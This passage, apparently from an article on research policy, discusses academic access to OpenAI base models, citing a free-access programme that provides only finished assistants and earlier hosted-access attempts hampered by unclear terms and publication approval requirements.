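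Axios reports that researchers who want wider access say the present limits hamper independent evaluation, reproducibility and safety work. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a programme of free access for 100,000 academics, but it doesn't meet this request because those selected get the company's most advanced models as finished assistants, without weights or training data. A researcher studying persona range would have a better assistant to test but no base model to compare it with.

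Hosting a base model for approved researchers is a compromise that lets the company keep the weights and monitor for misuse. OpenAI has tried this twice, and the problems with both attempts show what the terms would need to include. The Codex programme had no published criteria and no end date that researchers could plan around. Researchers using the GPT-4 base model needed permission to publish its outputs, which is a serious problem in a field that uses those outputs as evidence. Researchers would also need the model's token probabilities to measure perplexity.

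The company would have to decide whether to filter the output as well. A filter broad enough to block cruelty or prejudice would remove many of the speakers that tuned models already write badly.
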